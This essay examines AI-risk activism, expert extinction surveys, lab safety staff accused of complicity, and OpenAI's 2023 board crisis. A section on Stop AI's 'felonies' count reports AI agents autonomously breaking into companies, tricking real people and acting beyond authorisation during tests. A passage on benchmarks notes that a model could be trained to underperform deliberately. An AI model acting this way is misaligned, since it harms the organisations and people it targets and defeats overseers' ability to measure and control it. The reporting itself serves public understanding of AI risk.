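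A low median and the headline "experts warn of extinction" can both be accurate, because experts can warn of an outcome without predicting it. A surgeon who expects a patient to survive an operation must still disclose a 5% risk of death. A quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more, which pulls the mean up to 18%, well above the median of 10%. An activist can therefore quote the mean and an opponent the median from the same survey. An opponent who still says "a few per cent" is using the 2023 figure.

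These results don't support the claim that scientists think AI will probably kill everyone. Nor do they support "scientists put the chance of extinction at 10%", because the question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Journalists make similar mistakes. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% median a mean. NDTV put Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate that AI could kill everyone next to a different study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which more than 270 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030. That study defined a catastrophe as something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

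Critics also question whether the AI Impacts surveys are good evidence. In 2024 the group invited 19,874 people, and about 10% responded. Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. In the EA Forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader doubted that there could be so many experts. Another replied that AI Impacts had only meant experts in machine learning, which the respondents were, and that the 15% response rate in 2023 did not seriously undermine the conclusions. The same commenter thought it dishonest to cite a survey that you don't think provides evidence.

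Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. When researchers asked the audience at a public Harvard event on AI risk nearly the same question, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer AI Impacts' survey, but other biases could lower its estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. AI Impacts thinks its survey reaches too few people at frontier labs because those labs now publish less.

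Researchers can believe in the risk without supporting a pause. When researchers were asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower, and only 9% wanted much slower. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. Opinion may have changed since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though a different sample or question could explain some of the change.

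Colbourn's description of the risk as "real and significant" is a defensible summary of what many AI researchers believe. "Consensus" is too strong a word, since almost half of AI researchers put the risk below 10% and the field disagrees about what to do.

### Model size and exam scores as danger thresholds

In 2025, the LessWrong user 1a3orn made a more specific complaint while explaining why someone who wants a pause might not support PauseAI. 1a3orn criticized, among other things, the PauseAI website's proposal to require approval for large models, which gave 1 billion parameters as an example threshold. The site also proposed prohibiting models expected to score above 86% on a test called MMLU unless their developers could guarantee that the models were safe.

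Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A model with more of them can usually learn more, but the count doesn't reflect how much data the developer used or how long training took. A billion parameters was small for a language model even in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write passable short texts in 2019, had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. The rule would have covered nearly every well-known chatbot and many models that run on a laptop.

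MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and school mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The 86% limit therefore looks like an attempt to express "nothing better than GPT-4" as a number. Many people in the forum's pause debate that year also had GPT-4 in mind as the limit. By 2025 many models had passed the 86% limit, and 1a3orn pointed out that they had done no harm.

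The exam is a poor test of how dangerous a model is. It covers textbook knowledge, whereas regulators would mostly want to know whether a model can hack, deceive people or copy itself. A developer could also stay under the limit by training a model to get some answers wrong.

A defender of PauseAI replied that the website was probably out of date. They read the proposals as "keep the current level of AI, regulate stronger AI", and agreed that banning the existing versions of Llama, Meta's downloadable models, seemed silly in hindsight. They also didn't mind pausing too early. That position is coherent if pausing too early does little harm and pausing too late leads to extinction, but it isn't evidence that a billion-parameter model is dangerous.

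1a3orn was right about the size limit. Requiring approval is milder than a ban, and a billion parameters was only an example, but even most pessimists consider a model of that size harmless. The exam limit made some sense in 2023 but went out of date as models improved. PauseAI Global's 2026 charter asks for a halt to "the most powerful" systems, which no longer include models at either threshold. But a charter sets out aims and doesn't correct a policy proposal. The defender in 2025 only guessed that the page was old and didn't point to a retraction. PauseAI's lobbyists need better numbers, because an aide who asks what the group wants to ban may well look at its website.

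### How soon superintelligence could arrive

Jacobine's other objection was that protesters assume making language models bigger will certainly lead to superintelligence within a decade, with no further breakthrough. Jacobine called that idea controversial within EA, fringe among AI researchers and a joke to the general public.

Colbourn didn't defend it in that form. He said the danger did not come from language models alone, and that two other ingredients, "System 2" architecture (designs for slow, deliberate reasoning) and embodiment (AI in robots), were well on track. He put the chance of AGI within five years at about 50%, and the chance that AGI would bring doom at 90%. Together those make a 45% chance of doom by late 2029, several times what a typical AI researcher gives with no deadline.

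Language models have since improved a great deal. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI agents were negotiating contracts and making sales calls, with some errors, and AI systems had answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Besides making models larger, the labs trained them to reason at length before answering and gave them tools. This progress makes short timelines harder to dismiss as a joke, but it doesn't settle the argument about scaling, because Jacobine could call these methods the missing breakthroughs and Colbourn could call them the ingredients he had said were on track.

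The activists' claim also depends on very capable AI leading to AI that far exceeds people. Many who expect this soon have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, faster each time. Some experimental programs already rewrite their own code, and some of their changes make them better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, but cautions that such results do not by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

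Scientists inside and outside the labs now treat an intelligence explosion as a possibility worth planning for. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists among its authors Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the academics Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Asking what would follow an explosion doesn't mean predicting one, but "fringe" is a strange word for a question these people study. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, describes the field as divided on whether an intelligence explosion can happen.

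Forecasts for advanced AI differ as much as ever. In the title of a November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all". The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ by 56 years. The researchers answered in December 2024, before much of the recent progress.

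Activists who tell the public that superintelligence could arrive within a few years are repeating what some well-informed people believe. But researchers don't know that it will, so activists overstate what is known when they present it as certain.

### Stop AI's count of "felonies"

In November 2026 Stop AI claimed that there had been "29+ autonomous AI cyber felonies". The phrase recalls Felony Bench, a satirical website that tracks cases of AI models attacking real organisations during tests. MENA Startup Digest's *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests* reported that the site's total in August was 17 cases, eight involving OpenAI's models, eight Anthropic's and one Meta's.

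The underlying events are real. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the July attack on Hugging Face the first publicly known case of autonomous agents designing and carrying out such an attack. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site Smartmania, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. The agents also got into accounts at four other companies.

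Anthropic then checked its own logs and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reported that these ranged from hacking a website to tricking real people online. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May.

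| Where the figure comes from | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Companies whose systems or accounts its agents entered in July | 5 |
| Anthropic | Incidents in its own tests | 3 |
| Anthropic | Test runs involved in those incidents | 6 |
| Google | Companies that Gemini broke into | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | 19 |
| Felony Bench, August | Incidents across three companies | 17 |

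Whether 29 is right depends on what counts as one felony. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for 11 break-ins if each organisation counts once. Adding the Institute's 19 actions makes 30, close to Stop AI's figure, but that treats each action as a crime as serious as breaking into a company. Adding Google's three cases to Felony Bench's August total makes 20. Stop AI could have reached 29 honestly in several ways, but a reader who sees only the number can't tell which one it used.

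There is no official total to check it against. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

"Autonomous" is fair for the Hugging Face attack, which nobody told the agents to carry out. It's more misleading for some of the others, because testers had asked the models to hack something. In one case Willison quotes, an exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The testers had mistakenly connected the exercise to the internet, and the model misidentified the real site as part of the simulation and attacked it. Gemini stopped in each of its three cases after identifying the systems as a real company's. These cases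 are worrying failures of safety testing, but they are weaker evidence of AI systems defying their developers.

The word "felonies" overstates the evidence. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that someone knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) treated a company's liability for intrusions by an autonomous agent as an open question. "Dozens of unauthorised actions by AI models during tests" would have been accurate and still alarming.

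### When a simplification misleads

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. This is a good defence of "Pause AI", because people who read it on a placard learn what the protesters want and aren't misled, but a poor defence of "29+ felonies", which readers will take as a fact.

1a3orn also thought that PauseAI might be "throwing all the negative things they can find" into one list on its page about the risks of AI. The defender of the website thought that the page began with present harms to introduce ordinary readers gradually to the idea of extinction, which sounds exotic to them. Another commenter, who had reviewed research on protest, doubted that a few weak claims on a website would make protests backfire, since studies would probably have picked up such an effect. 1a3orn replied that some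 people object because they care about truth, whether or not the claims backfire.

Samin's test from the Pentagon dispute, whether people become more eager to attend as they learn more, separates these claims fairly well. Few people who joined a protest after hearing that experts warn of extinction would feel cheated if they looked up the survey, since half the researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. Someone who came because of the claim about 29 felonies might feel cheated after reading about the misnamed website.

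Activists also have less need to exaggerate than they may think. Colbourn argued that a 10% chance of AGI within five years, multiplied by a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, was already enough to justify shutting everything down. He said nobody would accept the resulting 1% risk of death from the nuclear or aviation industry. Jacobine objected that regulators in those industries use measured accident rates instead of multiplying guesses, and that campaigners who sound alarmist will lose credibility in the 99% of cases where the catastrophe doesn't happen. Colbourn said he would happily accept that loss of credibility. He added that there might be no extinction only because people like him had acted, which may be true but means that survival could never count as evidence against him.

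People at the labs have made equally blunt claims. When Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

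Coxon's sentence has the same fault as "scientists agree", because it attributes one belief to a large group. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former lab staff. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented.

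Some outside critics hold lab staff to the standard they would apply to a protester. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticised OpenAI's change of policy on military use, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted the proposal that an AI-designed virus could cause extinction. Making such a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and he thought the attempt would more likely fail.

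The AI safety community applies this standard less evenly. Marcus Abramovitch, who criticized PauseAI's "juvenile stunts", said that people who put the chance of doom above 90% are uncalibrated and that he wished PauseAI were less certain. Ben West, who had hosted the forum's pause debate, doubted that most of the group's supporters were that sure. Hubinger's estimate is far lower and he is open about his uncertainty, so Abramovitch's criticism doesn't apply to it, but it is still a personal judgement, as are most of the protesters' numbers. Lab staff know more about the models, which is a good reason to give their guesses more weight, but their employers have an interest in how powerful the models sound. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

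## Safety staff at frontier labs and the activists who call them complicit

Phuong's warning to viewers was a mild version of a charge activists make against anyone who works on safety at a frontier lab. In their view, these employees make the companies look more responsible than they are while helping to build something that could kill everyone. The employees often share the activists' fear, and some would also welcome a halt, but the two groups disagree about where a person with those beliefs should work.

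### Why people take the jobs

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe at a technical level. He said his team's main difficulty is now getting obviously useful safety features into Gemini, rather than working out the ideal approach, because hundreds of constraints interact and one change can have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Shah has some reason to rate his own occupation highly, but outsiders who invent and publish a safety method still can't install it themselves.

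Joe Carlsmith gave the most detailed first-hand defence in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how AI systems might seize power. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave and what it should value.

Carlsmith himself raised a good objection to this job, which is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He replied that a system can also cause a disaster by following instructions, as when King Midas got exactly what he wished for, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may turn out to be blurry. He also wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about.

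Carlsmith argued more broadly that a lab can do things other organisations can't, or can't do as well. Its staff can study the strongest models, publish frightening results, set an example of careful testing, and warn governments with the credibility of people who build the technology. Some of them also influence decisions that trade safety against commercial success, such as whether to release a model. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to use these opportunities well, and that the benefit probably outweighed the harm it did by speeding up the race. But he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing if that would cripple its business, as a pause might.

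He also imagined the AI industry without Anthropic and felt worse about it. He noted that the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would do instead. The world without Anthropic looks better if they would work for governments and nonprofits than if they would work at OpenAI.

A similar argument applies to individuals. Anthropic would have written instructions for Claude without Carlsmith, perhaps with the help of someone who worried less about catastrophe. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic too, adds that so many people in the industry genuinely want to race that better coordination wouldn't solve the problem. On this view, a careful person who stays out leaves the work to others without stopping it. The argument is much stronger for safety jobs than for jobs that make models more capable, where a talented recruit mostly speeds up the work that activists want to stop.

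Carlsmith conceded at least a 10% probability that this technology would destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic would cause this or play an important part in it. He had spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he knew for building superintelligence safely, and he summarised it as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. He thought the medical and economic benefits didn't justify the risk, so a company's only viable reason to build superintelligence was that somebody else would do it anyway. He supported a well-designed global halt on superintelligence until people understood far better how to build it safely, which is close to what PauseAI wants.

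### The charge of complicity

Elmore publicly called Carlsmith a "sellout" and explained why in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 interview on Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. She was especially annoyed that people congratulated Carlsmith for listing the reasons against taking the job and then taking it.

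One reader of Carlsmith's EA Forum post had the same reaction and thought he was straining to justify something he knew was wrong. By the reader's count, 16 people disagreed with this comment and three agreed. Someone else replied that Carlsmith might simply weigh the arguments differently, a more charitable explanation and at least as likely. But the critic also asked why Carlsmith hadn't considered working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. Carlsmith had written that most of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and that he wouldn't explain the details. He therefore wrote at length about whether the job was acceptable but said very little about whether it was better than the activists' alternative.

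Elmore calls the usual justification "the Anthropic defense", after the Nuremberg defendants who said they were following orders. Lab staff say they had to act because things would otherwise be worse, and she objects that they can make up whatever "otherwise" they like. Their argument is weak here, since nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but Elmore also has to guess what the labs would do if their most worried employees left.

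Part of Elmore's charge is that these employees make the company more respectable, including to its own staff. Carlsmith was much loved in effective altruism, and she thinks his arrival reassured colleagues who had doubts about working at Anthropic. Carlsmith also worried that people would read his move as an endorsement, and he wrote the post partly to say how limited that endorsement was. Unfortunately, many more people will hear that he joined Anthropic than will read his long post.

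In her forum comments, Elmore described AI safety work within EA as "a talent program for Anthropic". She accepted that people could in theory do useful technical research elsewhere, but thought those who trained for it usually ended up at a frontier lab. Carlsmith agreed that Anthropic might be absorbing too much of the community's talent and that this could make people less willing to criticise the company. He took the job there anyway because he thought it was a notably better place for this particular work.

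Another forum critic thought safety research at a lab was harmful on balance. Techniques for inspecting and steering a model can also make it easier to sell, and studying dangerous abilities might give colleagues ideas for building them.

Elmore told Shapira that technical safety researchers now either work for AI companies or depend on them for permission to look at the models. Shah roughly agrees, and sees that access as a reason to work inside a company. Elmore finds the situation unacceptable and wants outside regulators to have the power to inspect models, so that researchers don't need a company's goodwill.

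### Money, friends and the cost of leaving

Activists also say that salaries and friendships change people. The best discussion of this is in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where one commenter asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in the company. He could lose a lot of money if he concluded that a model was too dangerous to train further or release. Another said Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000, though Carlsmith's pay might differ.

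An Anthropic employee responded to the charge that shares and friends influence lab staff by saying that the value of their own shares barely affected their decisions. They thought they were influenced much more by other things, including their social circle, a secure high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. When someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that sways them, the employee admitted that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical.

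Carlsmith decided to keep the shares for now and reconsider later. He acknowledged that he valued the money for the freedom and security it would bring, the chance to help his family, and what he could give away. He also planned to live so that he could afford to leave Anthropic. Before joining, he had agreed with the company that he needed its approval only for writing about his own work there. He promised to treat being unable to write what he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

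Leaving may get harder with time even for someone who plans to give the money away. One employee in the thread had legally pledged to give half of their shares to charity. Anthropic adds up to three dollars for each dollar of shares that early employees donate, and one for later employees, within limits. The employee believed that many colleagues who could sell shares had used the proceeds to exercise options for more, because that could greatly increase what they gave later. If so, the donations these people hope to make depend heavily on the company's success.

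It would help if staff said in advance what would make them quit. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and readers asked him what would bring that about. One of them quoted Karnofsky's answer to a similar question, in which he spoke only for himself. If an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, Karnofsky would want no part in building it. If the signs were unclear, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, such as whether announcing one would push governments and rivals to act or whether they would laugh and carry on. He didn't think he could set a firm threshold.

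Karnofsky's answer is sensible if the aim is to make a good decision when the time comes, but it leaves outsiders almost no way to tell whether he has stayed too long. The unclear case is also the most likely one, because testers already struggle to tell whether a model is hiding something.

### How the two sides behaved

Elmore once announced that she was leaving the EA Forum. She said she had been a hypocrite for telling people they were deluded to think they could change an AI company from within while she was still trying to change EA from within. She said she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them, but lab employees could still contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving.

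On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office and gave the security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* (2025) describes a video call in which he told a fellow striker the story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Nearly two weeks into the strike, Anthropic hadn't publicly responded.

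Trazzi, who was fasting outside Google DeepMind in London, had more contact with staff. He wrote that people on the street had been very supportive, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. Staff who disapproved could walk past, so this shows only that he had some sympathisers. A LessWrong critic objected that hunger strikes are designed to make their target look like a villain. Trazzi denied portraying Hassabis as one and said he was asking for a commitment consistent with Hassabis's earlier statements about safety.

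Platformer reported that people at a protest outside OpenAI in March 2026, after the company's Pentagon deal, chanted "Quit your job!" and that someone had chalked the same words on the street. Many protesters felt that OpenAI's employees were complicit. One protester, dressed as a robot, had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies.

Around the same time, a LessWrong post encouraged disaffected OpenAI staff to stay and quietly work against the company instead of quitting. Somebody who had protested outside OpenAI called this dishonourable, because employees implicitly promise not to undermine their colleagues, and said that anyone who had lost faith in the company should leave. Another user thought that employees owe their employer certain work but not loyalty to its chief executive's aims, and saw nothing wrong with slacking off if it did more good than resigning. Secret sabotage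 would also give labs a good reason to stop hiring anyone who worries about extinction, which would hurt the people who joined in good faith.

Some lab staff argued with the activists directly. According to Elmore, Hubinger tried to persuade her during the forum's 2023 pause debate that conditional commitments were the way to slow AI down, and he helped write Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy. She now faults him for staying after the company abandoned such commitments.

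Elmore has also written an essay about a future international trial of the people who built dangerous AI. She told Shapira it would be just to jail those who knowingly put everyone at risk, although a government might offer leniency in return for help. She had written the essay mainly so that people at the labs would picture that outcome and leave while they could. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, only partly agreed. He thought a law should come first and any punishment should apply to what people did afterwards.

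Yudkowsky objected to the whole practice. By Elmore's account, he repeatedly compared her criticism of lab employees to executing prisoners of war, and told her he was afraid of what she would do if she had power in his movement. She replied that she was only shaming people, from a distance, for something they were still doing. The comparison seems poor, since lab employees are free to leave and many are well paid to stay. His worry about how a movement treats people once it has power is harder to dismiss, particularly after the essay about trials.

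### Whether shaming changes minds

Elmore thinks she needs to be harsh with lab employees. If she politely asks whether they have considered the ethics of their work, she thinks they will say that they have been thinking about AI safety for ten years and recite the company's reasons for building AI. An accusation about their motives, in her view, might get past this prepared answer and make them examine those motives. She expects good people to care more about what happens to the world than about the insult. She also says that the AI industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt.

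Shapira distinguished Elmore's moral criticism of people who join labs from her claims about their motives. He said that telling someone it is morally wrong to join a lab was valuable, and that few other people dared to do it. But he considered her claims about motives to be guesses, and said that when they offended people, those people stopped listening to the moral argument. Elmore told him, for example, that Carlsmith had joined Anthropic because it was the most exciting place for him to work. That may be true, but she can't know it. Carlsmith's published statement that he gave weight to money and security is much better evidence of his motives, and critics got it by asking him directly.

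The people Elmore called out don't appear to have changed course. Carlsmith still describes himself on the EA Forum as working on Claude's values at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had helped write the US government's AI policy, took a job at OpenAI after Elmore publicly called him a traitor. By her account, their first quarrel hurt him badly, and she was harsher with him from then on. Two public cases can't settle whether calling people out changes what they do, because there is no public record of people who quietly turn down offers from Anthropic.

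Shaming may have more effect on onlookers. One writer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith's anguished reasoning until he saw Elmore's verdict, which made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. He later interviewed her and said he usually found her views clarifying, whether or not people agreed with them. A forum user who disagreed with her farewell post admitted she might turn out to be right, and thought fear of social risk was the main reason more people didn't speak out against working at the labs. If that's true, a few loud critics could make it easier for others to object.

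But several of Elmore's existing supporters felt that she was attacking them. One had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts arguing for public advocacy and a pause, and told her it was a mistake to dismiss people like them. Another pointed to a survey of forum users in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, 21% wanted one if a particular event or threshold was reached, and only 5% wanted to accelerate. A defender replied that Elmore was instead criticising people who thought the labs might kill everyone but stayed friendly with their staff or took their money.

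That was a fair reading of the farewell post, but Elmore's criticism was sometimes less fair. In a later exchange, a sympathiser suggested that her angry posts were driving away undecided people, and guessed that her donors had found her through her more substantive writing. Elmore accused him of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Another commenter replied that the sympathiser had worked on a project making the case for grassroots lobbying of Congress, and was the kind of person she should consider hiring.

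Someone else in that discussion thought the anger was useful because it showed disillusioned people that there were others they could organise with. These people still care about the problems EA works on but are tired of its manners and professional culture, and feel they must keep quiet or leave. Both views could be right, since a tone that attracts disillusioned people may put off those who are still deciding. The $30,000 donor is slight evidence that Elmore's arguments reached people her later anger might have driven away.

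Activists most want lab staff to resign, and some have. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His warning that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" could have come from a protester's speech. But he left two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an event like that could easily lead someone to resign even if the protests had not influenced them.

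Shaming also works best on people with a conscience. If it persuades the most worried safety researchers to resign while everyone else stays, the lab carries on with fewer people who might object to a dangerous release. Elmore can reply that those researchers mainly provided reassurance, and that losing them would make it harder for the company to recruit and to believe its own account of itself. Whether their resignations would help depends on how much influence safety staff have.

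As a more practical alternative to shaming or congratulating lab staff, Shapira suggested that recruits set conditions before joining, such as the right to state on their public profile that they work at Anthropic and that somebody should stop it. If enough sought-after candidates insisted on this together, as a union would, the company might have to agree. Carlsmith did part of this alone when he published his estimate of the risk under his own name, after showing the post to Anthropic's communications staff. A LessWrong commenter suggested that employees who agreed with Carlsmith next ask whether Anthropic's policy team would say the same things to politicians.

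## Whether safety work inside the labs restrained them

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had the most formal power over the company, tried to use that power against a leader it no longer trusted. Most of the directors were independent and owned no part of the company. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* describes the unusual discretion that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards as a counterweight to the pressure for profit. If insiders could ever stop a frontier lab in such a case, it would be through a board like this.

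### OpenAI's board and its safety staff

On 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with it. More than 90% of the staff threatened to quit, as OODA Loop recounts, and Altman returned within days. Wade and Bach (2023) noted that three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Two of the three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism.

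Toner gave her reasons the following May. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied, and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said he had also repeatedly misinformed them about the company's few formal safety processes. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes her as saying this made it "virtually impossible" to know how well those processes worked. Executives had told the board they couldn't trust Altman, but some of them later played this down, by her account in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

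The new directors disputed her version. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers wrote in The Economist that a law firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. Toner herself denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted it. So the board was trying to replace a chief executive it didn't trust, not to halt a dangerous model, and it failed because his staff opposed it. That is still bad news for anyone relying on a board to halt development, because the staff would lose much more from a long halt than from a new boss.

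Toner and McCauley, who had been the internal check on OpenAI, wrote in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them, according to Business Insider. Their former role gives this conclusion some weight. Toner also called for outside auditors.

OpenAI's safety researchers were leaving by then. In July 2023 the company had set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that date. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and then lost his own board seat. When he left, he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, but EA Forum readers wondered whether he meant it.

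Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. He said those who left hadn't coordinated and were "individually giving up". The count comes from a critic, but the departures of both Superalignment leaders are publicly documented.

The terms of OpenAI's exit agreements also became public in May. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises press reports, they contained clauses against criticising the company that could put a departing employee's equity at risk. Altman acknowledged the problem and promised to revise the agreements. The inside game relies partly on safety staff leaving and raising the alarm if a lab becomes reckless, and these agreements gave them a large financial reason to stay quiet.

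On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four still there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to give his name. The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism about risk, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed. They did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. They did not ask for a pause or a slowdown.

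### How the companies treated outside oversight

Governments might restrain the labs if boards and staff couldn't. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and follow them, which several companies had already promised to do. Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, which argued in August 2024 that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to remove the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

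Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company for opposing the bill. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make powerful AI safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop it responsibly. They added that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so although a company can favour federal law over state law in good faith, OpenAI was in practice arguing for no binding rule for some time.

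The complaint against Google DeepMind was narrower. In Seoul in May 2024, Google had signed international commitments to be open about how it assessed the risks of its models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without the usual safety document, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental. PauseAI protested about this in London in June 2025, and about 60 British parliamentarians later signed its letter of complaint. Nobody has shown that the delay caused harm, but it mattered because the public already had the model and publishing on time was one of the easiest promises to keep.

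After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board said the company's mission would need far more capital, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a social purpose against profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors. A commentary from The Fletcher School treats the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety. However, the nonprofit's one serious attempt to use its authority, in 2023, had already failed, so the new structure may have taken away less of its power than critics feared.

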